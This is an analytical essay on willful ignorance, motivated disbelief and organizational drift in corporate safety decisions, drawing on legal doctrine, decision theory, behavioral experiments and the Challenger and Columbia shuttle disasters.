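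Sarch starts from the idea that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. A willfully ignorant person shows this by taking the risk and again by declining to find out. Ferzan, reviewing the book, explains that Sarch treats these two kinds of culpability combined as equivalent to knowledge. But Sarch thinks they don't always add up to that much, so he wants courts to use the doctrine more narrowly than they do. He would also extend it, though, to companies whose employees culpably keep one another ignorant. Another legal philosopher, Gideon Yaffe, has used an expected-utility model to try to explain why the willfully ignorant are sometimes as culpable as those who know. In *Ignorance Lost* (2018), Sarch replies that Yaffe's proof has gaps in some realistic cases and depends on people's motives more than criminal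 law usually does.

Ordinary people seem to blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident, according to the experiments reviewed in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025). One reason is that people suspect the ignorance isn't genuine. Another is that they think the willfully ignorant are more likely to have done the same thing had they known. In one experiment, a chief executive launched a product without knowing it was harmful. If he had chosen to stay ignorant, participants thought it more likely that he would have launched it even with full information. When the researchers told participants what he would have done, his choice to stay ignorant had less effect on how much they blamed him.

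The participants reasoned that people look for information only if it could change what they do, so a person who doesn't look must have made up his mind. This is sensible for most decisions, but it can fail when the law penalizes people more heavily if they knew.

### What it is worth not to know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who is deciding alone and wants to maximize that payoff. Without a test, the best a company can do is to pick the one action with the highest average payoff. With a test, it can pick the best action for each result. If u is the payoff, a the action and s the test result, then

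max over a of E[u(a)] ≤ E[ max over a of E[u(a) | s] ]

The right-hand side can't be smaller because the company can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. It is larger if some result would change the decision. The only good reason for a company in this position to turn down a free test is that no result would change its decision.

Good's proof requires the payoff to depend only on what the company does and what the world is like. It fails if the payoff also depends on what the company knew, as it does when courts punish a knowing wrong more heavily than an unknowing one.

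Suppose a product will bring in a profit of 100, and there is an 80% chance that it has a dangerous defect. A redesign would remove the defect and leave a profit of 60. If the company sells a defective product, it can expect to pay a penalty of 150 if it knew about the defect and 20 if it didn't. A test that costs 1 would show for certain whether the product has the defect.

If the company tests, there is a 20% chance that the product is sound and earns 100, and an 80% chance that it is defective. The company would redesign a defective product, because that earns 60, while knowingly selling it would lose 50. Testing therefore earns 68 on average, or 67 after paying for the test. Not testing earns 100 with an 80% chance of having to pay 20, which averages 84, so the company doesn't test. Even if the test were free, the company would pay up to 16 to avoid seeing the result.

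| Penalty for selling a defective product | Sell without testing | Test first | Redesign without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 if the company knew, 20 if it didn't | 84 | 67 | 60 |
| 20 whether it knew or not | 84 | 83 | 60 |
| 150 whether it knew or not | -20 | 67 | 60 |

The second and third rows show that Good's result holds again when knowledge has no effect on the penalty. If the penalty is always 20, the company will sell the product whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing and testing loses the company only the price of the test. If the penalty is always 150, the test is worth paying for because it can save the company from redesigning a sound product. The third row also applies if courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. Not testing then brings an expected loss of 20, so the company tests.

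Raising the penalty for knowing harm, even from 150 to 1,500, wouldn't produce this change. The first row would stay the same, because a company that tests always redesigns a defective product and never pays the penalty. The company's choice depends instead on the chance that a court will recognize its ignorance as deliberate. With the figures above, the company is better off testing once that chance is more than about one in six.

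But the doctrine doesn't always remove the incentive. Suppose the chance of a defect is 30% instead of 80%. Selling without a test then still earns more than testing, 94 against 87. A 30% suspicion isn't a belief in a high probability, so the company wouldn't be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*. A company can therefore avoid the doctrine by stopping its inquiries while it is only a little worried.

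The example also complicates the argument about blame. The company in the first row avoids the test because it would act on a bad result. Luban's question would therefore partly excuse it, and an observer who reasoned like the participants in the experiment would wrongly conclude that it meant to sell the product regardless. If the redesign instead turned the profit into a loss of 60, the company would lose less by selling a product with a known defect, at a loss of 50, so it would sell the product whatever it knew. It would still avoid the test, because ignorance cuts the penalty by 130. Both companies cancel the same test, so a jury can't tell from the cancellation which kind of company it is judging.

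This may be why the equal-blame argument has been so hard to settle. Sarch opens his book with a different argument, that if ignorance were always a defense, people would have a clear incentive to stay ignorant while committing crimes. That incentive is the same whether or not the person would have stopped had he known, and it gives judges a reason to punish chosen ignorance even where it is somewhat less wicked than knowledge. Kennedy, like Husak and Callender, says this is not a good enough reason to convict someone of a crime he didn't quite commit.

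### What people do when looking is free

Companies and their managers may also avoid knowledge for reasons unrelated to the courts. A manager who learns that a product is dangerous has to either stop selling it or think of himself as someone who sells dangerous products. Guilt could replace the legal penalty in the example above without changing the arithmetic.

The classic experiment is in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them, and 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, the player's own payoffs were the same, but there was an even chance that the stranger's were swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both. Players could click a button to find out for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of those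 took the $6. Among players who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% took the $6.

A player who takes the $6 without looking gives up the chance to help when help is needed, but the choice is not in itself unkind, since the stranger can expect $3 on average either way. Some of the 44% were also not avoiding anything, because a purely selfish player has no use for the information, and 26% of players were selfish when they knew the stranger's payoffs. But about 38% of all players in the second version took the $6 without looking. Even if that group included every selfish player, roughly one player in eight took the $6 without looking but would probably have split the money if told the stranger's payoffs.

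Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind version of the experiment, which makes it less likely that players were only trying to impress the experimenter. Spiekermann offers a more charitable reading, that some players may sincerely think fairness calls for a sacrifice only when they know it will do good. A manager could hold the same view about a suspected defect, and it would still give him a convenient reason not to act.

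The largest summary, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues titled *Ignorance by Choice*, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

Vu and colleagues think the results fit people looking for an excuse while keeping a good opinion of themselves, and two findings support this reading. According to Sliwa's summary for the American Psychological Association, people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information by default, as one would expect if those who look mostly meant to be generous anyway. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes two studies in which participants said how altruistic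 they were before deciding whether to learn more. Ignorance no longer gave them an excuse, and 80% were willing to find out.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used versions of the button game. Overall, 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies and depended heavily on how the experimenters set up the choice. People stayed ignorant most often when ignorance was the default, less often when they had to choose actively, and least often when they saw the information unless they declined it. Time pressure increased ignorance. Some participants stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, so this willingness isn't limited to the worked example. But researchers found no effect in Norwegian samples, in some donation experiments or in situations built on trust. Grossman and Hua add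 that inattention may explain a sizable share of the ignorance.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, and the studies in the meta-analysis all took place in the United States, in Western Europe or online. The participants had no boss, sales target or lawyer in the experiments. So the percentages can't be used to estimate how many executives would cancel a safety test. But the conditions that made ignorance more common are familiar in companies. A company won't learn a valve's failure rate unless somebody requests the test, justifies the cost and waits for the result, often with a launch date approaching.

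The experiments also suggest a limit on what courts can do. Participants avoided the information even though nobody would have punished them for having it. If managers behave similarly, punishing chosen ignorance as severely as knowledge would remove their legal reason for not looking, but they would still have a personal one.

It is also uncertain how long unwelcome information changes people's behavior. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster studied consumption of intensively farmed meat in the laboratory and in university canteens. Diners who remained willfully ignorant of farming practices ate more of this meat. Those who preferred to avoid the evidence reacted particularly strongly when they got it, but the effect disappeared within two weeks.

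## The case that firms talk themselves out of believing

A company can decline to pay for a study, but it can't stop evidence from turning up. Customers complain, suppliers pass on worrying animal tests, and a technician opens a returned valve although his boss told him not to. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), an economic theory of collective delusion in organizations and markets, models avoiding information before it arrives separately from distorting it afterwards.

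Willful blindness and motivated disbelief leave people in different states of mind. The head of the heater division still suspects the valve after she cancels the test, while the managers who blame the owners lose their suspicion as they read the fire reports. The managers may also have many documents about the valve, while she will have few.

### Nine reports and two readers

Suppose a manager thinks the valve is as likely to be dangerous as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Over the winter she receives nine independent pieces of evidence, six signs of harm and three signs of safety, each strong enough to double the odds in its direction.

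odds of harm = 2^6 ÷ 2^3 = 8

By the end of the winter, she should be 89% sure that the valve is dangerous, or odds of 8 to 1. A colleague with the same file takes the signs of safety at face value but finds some weakness in every sign of harm, so each sign of harm raises the colleague's odds of danger by a factor of only 1.2.

odds of harm = 1.2^6 ÷ 2^3 = 0.37

He ends up putting the probability of harm at 27%, even though he has read everything and became more worried after each of the six signs. If he had discounted only one sign, he would have reached 83%, so someone checking any single judgment would find little wrong. His estimate is so low because he discounted all six by the same small amount.

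More evidence of the same kind makes the colleague's estimate worse. After a second winter with the same mix, the manager would be more than 98% sure of the danger and her colleague would be down to 12%. He gets two signs of harm for every sign of safety, but the two together raise his odds of danger by only 44%, while the one sign of safety halves them.

He might be right about the signs of harm, since fire reports are often poor evidence, but then he should also ask how good the evidence of safety is. If he gave all nine items a weight of 1.2, he would end at 63%, less worried than the manager but more worried than when he started.

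### Belief needs a justification

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the most influential psychological account of this habit. Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like. When they want to reach a conclusion, they try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into new theories. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that they could have made the opposite case if they had wanted to. If they can't build a plausible case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

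In one of Kunda's experiments, women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Heavy coffee drinkers found it less convincing than light drinkers did, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, caffeine habits made no such difference. In a later experiment, Kunda and B. R. Sherman gave people a study showing that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a disease. Readers whose own habits the result threatened found fewer strengths in the study's methods. They still rated its stronger features above its weaker ones, though, so they were reading carefully but judging it more harshly. Both experiments came from Kunda's own group, so they are weaker support than an independent repetition would be.

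A better-known experiment, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1979, tested supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Each person read one study finding that executions deter crime and another finding that they don't, and judged the study that contradicted their view more harshly. They gave respectable reasons, such as small samples or missing controls, but whether they raised these objections depended on the study's result. Afterwards the two camps were further apart. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, they again found biased judgments of the studies' quality but much less evidence that people's attitudes had moved apart.

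Kunda notes that the experimenters in the original procedure gave readers lists of criticisms of the studies. People who had read one study but hadn't yet seen its list moved toward its conclusion, whatever they had believed before. Inside a company, a scientist who knows what is wrong with every unfavorable study may have the same effect as the lists.

Many of these results have an innocent explanation, which critics pressed hard in the 1970s. If somebody already has good reason to think a product is safe, a report that it is unsafe is more likely to be wrong. Coffee drinkers may have thought caffeine harmless before they read anything. Researchers usually rule this out by giving people a stake at random, so that those who want opposite answers start with the same beliefs. In an experiment by William Klein and Kunda, people watched a man get a perfect score on a history quiz, expecting him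 to be either their partner or their opponent in a later game. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than his future partners did, and thought that luck mattered more and that the average student was better at history. They still rated him above average, because they had just seen his score.

If people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, those with a lot of ambiguous evidence can persuade themselves of more than those with a little. Kunda cites an experiment in which men who expected to date a woman didn't rate her as more likable, apparently because the experimenters had told them only about such things as her favorite foods and colors. A company with forty toxicology reports has far more material than those men had for justifying what it wants to believe.

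It isn't clear that caring about accuracy helps. When people have no stake in the answer, telling them that they will have to justify their judgments reduces several common errors, but only if they hear this before they see the evidence. Kunda suspected in 1990 that a strong need to be right might make the bias worse in people who also want a particular answer, because they would work harder to justify that answer. Nobody had seriously tested this then.

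### Plaintiffs and defendants

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, measured the effect of a financial stake. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the motorcyclist sought $100,000. Business students all read the same 27 pages of testimony, and the researchers randomly made them plaintiffs or defendants. A judge had read the same pages and set an award of $30,560, which the students didn't know. Before bargaining, they guessed the award and could earn money or course credit for guessing well. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the judge's figure applied.

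In earlier studies with the same case, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice defendants'. In this one, pairs who bargained in the ordinary way were about $21,800 apart on average. Across the whole experiment, pairs who settled were about $6,600 apart, and those who didn't were about $41,800 apart. Because of the bias, the students ran up fees arguing over a figure that both sides had been trying to predict.

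The researchers asked half the pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average gap fell to under $5,000, and only one of these 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%), so the comparison rests on ten failures. In earlier work, warning students about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to suffer from it and thought themselves immune.

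In another version of the experiment, reported in 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer found that pairs settled less often if they learned which side they were on before reading the testimony than if they learned it afterwards. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people read. By the same logic, a company's safety reviewer would do better to read the file before hearing what the launch is worth.

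Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that version in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian comparison of the two studies put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful, which seems generous, although the direction of the result alone does favor a small bias over none. The original percentages are not a sound basis for estimating bias in a boardroom.

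*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a Pennsylvania field study that linked self-serving judgments to breakdowns in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards. In a laboratory study, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators on each side of a simulated dispute judged whatever favored them to be fair. Legal training does not eliminate this bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, report that earlier research had found self-serving judgments among practicing lawyers as well as students.

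### Why colleagues don't correct one another

In a lawsuit, the opposing side challenges the plaintiff's wishful thinking. People in a company mostly want the same answer, though we might still expect them to notice one another's mistakes. Bénabou's model explains why intelligent colleagues might miss those mistakes even when they all see the same bad news.

Several people work on a joint project. Each decides whether to put in more effort, which costs c. The value of the project, θ, is high if it is sound and low if it is flawed. Each person eventually receives

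U = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where effort is 1 or 0, and α is the share of a person's result that depends on what he does himself. If α is small, he is mostly at the mercy of his colleagues.

Bénabou adds that people live with their expectations before they get the result. Someone who expects a good outcome enjoys looking forward to it, and someone who expects a bad one dreads it. This feeling counts for s times the expected outcome. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a person's total is

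total = − c × own effort + s × expected U + actual U

Before anyone decides on effort, everyone sees the same signal, good or bad. A person who gets bad news can accept it and stop investing. Or he can deny it by explaining it away, forgetting it or not thinking about it, perhaps at some mental cost. He then remembers the news as good and invests. But if he habitually denies bad news, he knows that his memory of good news proves little, and he goes back to the odds he started with.

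Suppose the project is worth +10 if sound and −10 if flawed, and has an 80% chance of being sound. Effort costs 1, α is 0.25, s is 0.3, and denial has no mental cost. Now suppose the news is bad.

If everyone else accepts the news, nobody else invests. A person who also accepts it gets 0. If he denies it, he loses 1 in effort and later 2.5, his own share of the damage. Since people in this group normally face facts, he trusts his memory and looks forward to a payoff of 10, and that anticipation is worth 3 to him. Denial leaves him at −0.5, so he is better off accepting the news.

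If everyone else denies the bad news, they all carry on investing in a flawed project. A person who accepts the news can't stop them. He will lose 7.5 because of what they do, and dreading that loss takes away another 2.25, for a total of −9.75. If he joins them, he pays 1 and loses the full 10, but he now thinks there is an 80% chance that all is well, so he expects 6, and the hope is worth 1.8. His total is −9.2, so he is better off denying the news.

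| | He accepts the bad news | He denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else accepts it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Everyone else denies it | −9.75 | −9.2 |

The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either pattern. Once they all deny it, no one gains by being the first to stop, although each would be 9.2 better off if they all stopped together.

One person's denial makes denial more attractive to the rest when a flawed project does more damage if people keep working on it, which in the model means that θ is below zero when the news is bad. The share of colleagues who accept the news affects the gain from denial only through the term

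s × r × (1 − α) × θ × (share of colleagues who accept the news)

where θ is the project's value after bad news and r is how far the person trusts his own memory of good news. If θ is negative, each colleague who faces the facts makes denial less tempting, and each who doesn't makes it more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion." If θ is positive, the effect reverses. A salesman who keeps making calls in a mild recession is doing his colleagues a favor, and his optimism makes the bad news easier for them to accept.

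For denial and realism both to be stable, the damage also has to be large enough. If q is the probability that the project is sound, the condition is

(1 − q) × (high value − low value) < (1 − α) × (− low value)

The right-hand side is what a person loses through his colleagues' delusions. In the example it is 7.5, against 4 on the left. Even then, s has to fall in a middle range, here roughly 0.26 to 0.35. Whatever their colleagues do, people who care less than that about hope and dread face the facts, and people who care more are in denial.

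Rank also matters, because a worker may lose his job if the chief executive loses touch with reality, while the chief executive loses little if a worker is too hopeful. When the difference is large enough, subordinates adopt the leader's attitude to bad news without being ordered to, and the leader hardly responds to theirs. Bénabou also finds that a group has reason to protect dissenters in advance, but that its members may unanimously prefer not to hear bad news once it has come and the money is spent.

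In Bénabou's model, the people in denial bear the losses. The model fits a bank loaded with bad mortgages or a firm like Enron, where employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and most never sold, though they could have. It fits harm to outsiders less well. If the heater company expects to pay for only three of 20 fires, its staff have little to fear from the other 17 and no need to tell one another that they won't happen.

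Employees who cared about the victims would need to talk themselves out of believing in the danger. The model allows for altruism among colleagues, and it seems reasonable to extend this to people outside the firm. An engineer who would be horrified to burn down somebody's home has a stronger motive to blame a fire on the sofa by the vent than one who wouldn't mind. If so, motivated disbelief is partly a failing of decent people, and a company can't prevent it by hiring people with a conscience.

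There is less evidence for the whole model than for its parts. When Bénabou wrote, he knew of no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and he relied on case histories such as NASA's and Enron's. He had more evidence about individuals. David Eil and Justin Rao, and Markus Möbius and colleagues, separately gave people repeated information about their rank on an IQ test and paid them for estimating it accurately. Both teams found that people underreacted to bad news, and underreacted less or not at all to good news. But Alexander Coutts (2019), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found no difference between how people responded to information they cared about and information they didn't. So it isn't settled whether people generally discount bad news because it is unwelcome.

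### Believing it in order to sell it

In Bénabou's model, people deny bad news because doing so feels better. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed another motive in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), arguing that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story, and may give himself away by looking nervous, controlling his manner too tightly or thinking too hard. Somebody who believes the story has nothing to hide. If the story turns out to be false, other people are also likely to punish him less than they would a liar.

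The argument's weak point is its assumption that liars give themselves away. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If listeners are that bad at spotting lies, liars have little reason to believe their own. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these experiments involve strangers, low stakes and no chance to ask questions, and that people detect lies better in real life. A salesman facing a regular customer, or an executive whom a lawyer will question for two days, certainly has a harder time hiding a lie than a student on videotape.

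Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. Everyone did a demanding mental task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those conversations, everyone privately estimated how well they had done. Those who expected to persuade somebody were more overconfident, although they knew no more about their results than the others did. The researchers also gave people imperfect feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance, and the more confident people were more persuasive.

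With Egon Tripodi, they looked for the same thing outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). Organizers of international debating competitions assign sides at random, and the debaters came to think that the facts favored whichever side they had drawn. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies. The result supports the idea that arguing a case changes what people believe, but the study did not directly repeat the 2019 experiments, and two of the same researchers worked on both. The debaters also argued their side for only about an hour, while a company spokesman may argue the same side for twenty years.

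If the theory is right, companies have been selecting for self-deception without intending to. The manager who sincerely thinks the heater is safe will do better with retailers, regulators and juries than one who hides his doubts, and is more likely to be promoted.

### Sincere or pretending

A skeptic can accept all this and still doubt that executives who deny a danger believe what they say. Sincere executives and good liars give the same denials, so asking them won't help. Memos won't help either if their writers expected a lawyer to read them one day.

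The experimenters had the same problem, and dealt with it by paying students for accurate guesses. A plaintiff who privately expected the judge to award $30,000 gained nothing by guessing $50,000, and could lose part of the reward. The payments were small, so some students may still have guessed in their side's favor. But when Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele raised the reward for accuracy tenfold, the debaters' bias remained, which is hard to explain if they were only pretending.

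These results show that sincere bias exists, but not that it can make someone who would otherwise be nearly certain of a danger confident of safety, as in the example of the nine reports. Kunda's coffee drinkers and quiz opponents moved only part of the way toward what they wanted to think. If a manager should be 89% sure that a valve is dangerous and has talked himself down to 60%, he is sincerely biased but still thinks it is probably dangerous. He couldn't use the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for people who actually believe that a fact doesn't exist. Defendants who want that exception have to claim a much larger distortion than most experiments have produced, though no experiment has tested people who had years to persuade themselves, a career at stake and a research department to help them.

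Outside the laboratory, the better evidence of what people believed is still what they did to protect themselves or what they did with their own money, which economists have studied statistically. The evidence should also date from the time of the decision, because an executive who only half believes a reassurance at first may believe it completely after repeating it to customers and regulators for ten years. He would then be sincere on the witness stand, but his sincerity would be weak evidence of what he thought when he approved the product.

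## The case that organizations drift into harm

The managers who blamed the heater's owners wanted a particular answer, and the division head who cancelled the test feared one. The engineers who signed waivers for slower and slower valves didn't need either motive to end up approving some that didn't close. After a disaster, an organization's leaders would probably like outsiders to believe that they drifted into harm in the same way, so it matters how good the evidence for such drift is. Most of it comes from one case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

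The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Its two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber-like seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The seals in one joint failed. A presidential commission learned that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned the night before the launch against flying in the cold.

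The commission's report made the managers look reckless. Congress had given the shuttle too little money, so NASA relied on fees from satellite companies, which rose with the number of flights. Managers who cared mainly about the schedule overrode the engineers and then, apparently against the rules, did not tell their superiors about the argument. They looked like amoral calculators. Vaughan thought so too at first, and chose the case because she wanted an example of misconduct outside business. But in the book she finished in time for the disaster's tenth anniversary, she argued that the managers had made a mistake while following the rules.

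### Rules that nobody had broken

The commission had made NASA and its contractors hand over their papers on the boosters, which then went to the National Archives. Vaughan put the collection at more than 200,000 documents. In *Theorizing disaster*, a later account of how she reached her theory, Vaughan (2004) gives a smaller figure of over 122,000 pages, plus about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. On either count, few researchers have seen so much of what people inside an organization wrote while they were making a bad decision.

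Diane Vaughan looked up the rules behind the three most controversial alleged violations in the Challenger commission's report and found that the managers had complied in all three cases. For example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after a flight with extensive O-ring damage. The manager of the booster project waived it before every remaining flight that year without fixing the seals. The commissioners thought he had ignored a ban on flying. But at NASA a launch constraint meant that an item needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and allowed an exception.

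Other evidence also looked different in context. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. They came from a NASA procedure, written before the first flight, that required engineers to decide whether the risks that remained after every precaution were acceptable. The commission had also reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. But Ray had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable. He listed several possible changes and later worked on the team that made them.

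She is less convincing about Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo. She points out that "catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and that more than 700 parts shared it. NASA's managers may well have read the word that way. But Boisjoly became Thiokol's most vigorous opponent of the launch, so he probably meant more than the official category. More generally, showing that a manager followed the waiver procedure establishes that he broke no rule, but not that he was right to be unworried.

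### From anomaly to acceptable risk

Vaughan read the papers in order and repeatedly found the same sequence of decisions. A shuttle came back with O-ring damage that the engineers hadn't predicted. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters formally recognized a higher risk. They analyzed the damage to find its cause and work out how much the joint could withstand. They then reclassified the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. If it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case.

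Each decision was easy to defend at the time. The shuttle was a new design and NASA meant to reuse it, so everyone expected parts to come back needing repair. Most flights had no booster damage at all. When damage occurred, it seemed to have a local cause, which the engineers found and fixed, and the next few flights had none. Vaughan thinks the group might have noticed the danger if the damage had all come at once or had appeared on every flight.

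Simple arithmetic shows how far such a process can go. Suppose a group accepts anything up to 10% worse than the worst result that has so far ended safely. The rule sounds cautious, since nobody ever goes far beyond experience. But every safe result moves the limit:

limit after n steps = original limit × 1.1^n

If each step loosens the limit by 10%, ten steps raise it to about 2.6 times the original. A heater company that began with a limit of 2 seconds would then accept valves that take 5.2 seconds to close. If its engineers had measured every valve against the original specification, a 10% tolerance would have kept the limit at 2.2 seconds, no matter how many winters had gone well.

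A clean record is also a poor guide to how close the danger is. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 at the original limit and doubles with each step past it. The group then has about a 90% chance of getting through the first nine steps without a disaster, and about a one in ten chance of a disaster on the tenth.

The 24 successful shuttle launches before Challenger's last flight were weak evidence for NASA managers' low estimate of the risk. According to *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, the managers put the chance of a crash on launch at one in 100,000, while Feynman, working from past performance, put it at about one in 100. If Feynman was right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 launches would succeed. That run of successes was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under his, although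 the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand.

The engineers had calculations as well as a clean record, and they claimed a safety margin of three. Feynman answered that a bridge meant to carry a load without cracking has no safety margin if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. This is a good criticism of the engineers' reasoning, but it doesn't contradict Vaughan's account, which tries to explain how competent people came to find that reasoning persuasive.

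### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan gives three causes that worked together. One is the work group's culture, the shared belief in acceptable risk that its members built up with each decision. That belief explains how their standard moved, but not why they never stopped to find out what was wrong with the joint. They knew that the boosters worked but not why they worked as they did, and they were increasingly anxious about it.

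Diane Vaughan attributes NASA's decision to keep flying the shuttle to what she calls the culture of production. NASA had won support for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising Congress a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by flying often. Stopping for months of tests would have broken that promise. Engineers were used to such constraints because their profession trains them to work within budgets and look for a design that is good enough. NASA had also contracted out much of the hands-on work, and its engineers spent their time supervising contractors and filling in forms. Completing every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were right.

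In 1992 the manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank, which was expensive, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. This makes drift harder to separate from motivated disbelief. Cost influenced which problems people studied, and it could do so without anyone at NASA wanting to believe the O-rings were safe. A group can judge all its evidence honestly and still go wrong if its budget determines which evidence it collects.

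Her remaining cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's division of work keeps information from people who would act on it. NASA held a four-level review before each launch, in which people from outside the work group had the job of attacking its analysis. At the lowest level, the engineers brought thick packages of charts, and the arguments could last all day. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and left out the ambiguous data. Reviewers could challenge only what the work group showed them. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

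This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Everyone in the review knew the O-rings were being damaged, but they relied on the work group to tell them how much it mattered. The distinction between concealment and divided knowledge also comes up in many company cases, including General Motors' years-long failure to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch.

### The night before the launch

On January 27 the forecast for the night was 22°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, a figure they took from earlier flights. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the advice by telephone.

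The engineers made their case badly. They wanted a decision before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin, so they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found mistakes. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, adds that Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches. Hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the argument about cold. NASA's managers always challenged such presentations, but this time they were unusually harsh.

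Thiokol's team asked for a private break. While they were off the line, a senior manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation without asking their engineers to agree. The launch went ahead at 36°F. People at the other sites had not known that the engineers still objected, and the engineers had not known that people elsewhere were expecting NASA to call off the launch.

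After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, plotted booster damage against temperature for every flight and found a clear link with cold. The work group had never made that chart, and nobody thought to make it on the night before the launch. Vaughan blames their habits. NASA demanded rigorous numbers before it would believe anything, which was sensible when engineers were arguing that it was safe to launch. But she thinks that when they argued for delay in conditions nobody had met before, the intuition of the people closest to the seals should have been enough. Several engineers said afterwards that they hadn't had the data to convince NASA, although they had.

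She also reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage, not a disaster. The one who feared a disaster had said nothing because he didn't think it was his place to speak. This matters for the choice between explanations, since people who expected only more damage weren't knowingly risking seven lives. But the engineers gave these accounts after the deaths, when their incentives were mixed. An engineer who had objected would have looked wise if he said he had foreseen the explosion, but he would also have had to explain why he hadn't fought harder.

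### A second shuttle

At the end of her 1996 book, Vaughan noted that NASA was short of money again and that most of the senior people who had lived through Challenger had left. She predicted another accident. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned.

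In Newswise's *Space Shuttle NASA Expert Author of Challenger Disaster Book*, she describes the same background to both accidents: an inadequate budget, cutbacks, and top administrators who had come to think of space flight as routine. The board that investigated Columbia largely agreed. According to HSTalks' recorded lecture *NASA influence of a strong organizational culture*, the board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and that NASA was again relying on past success instead of sound engineering.

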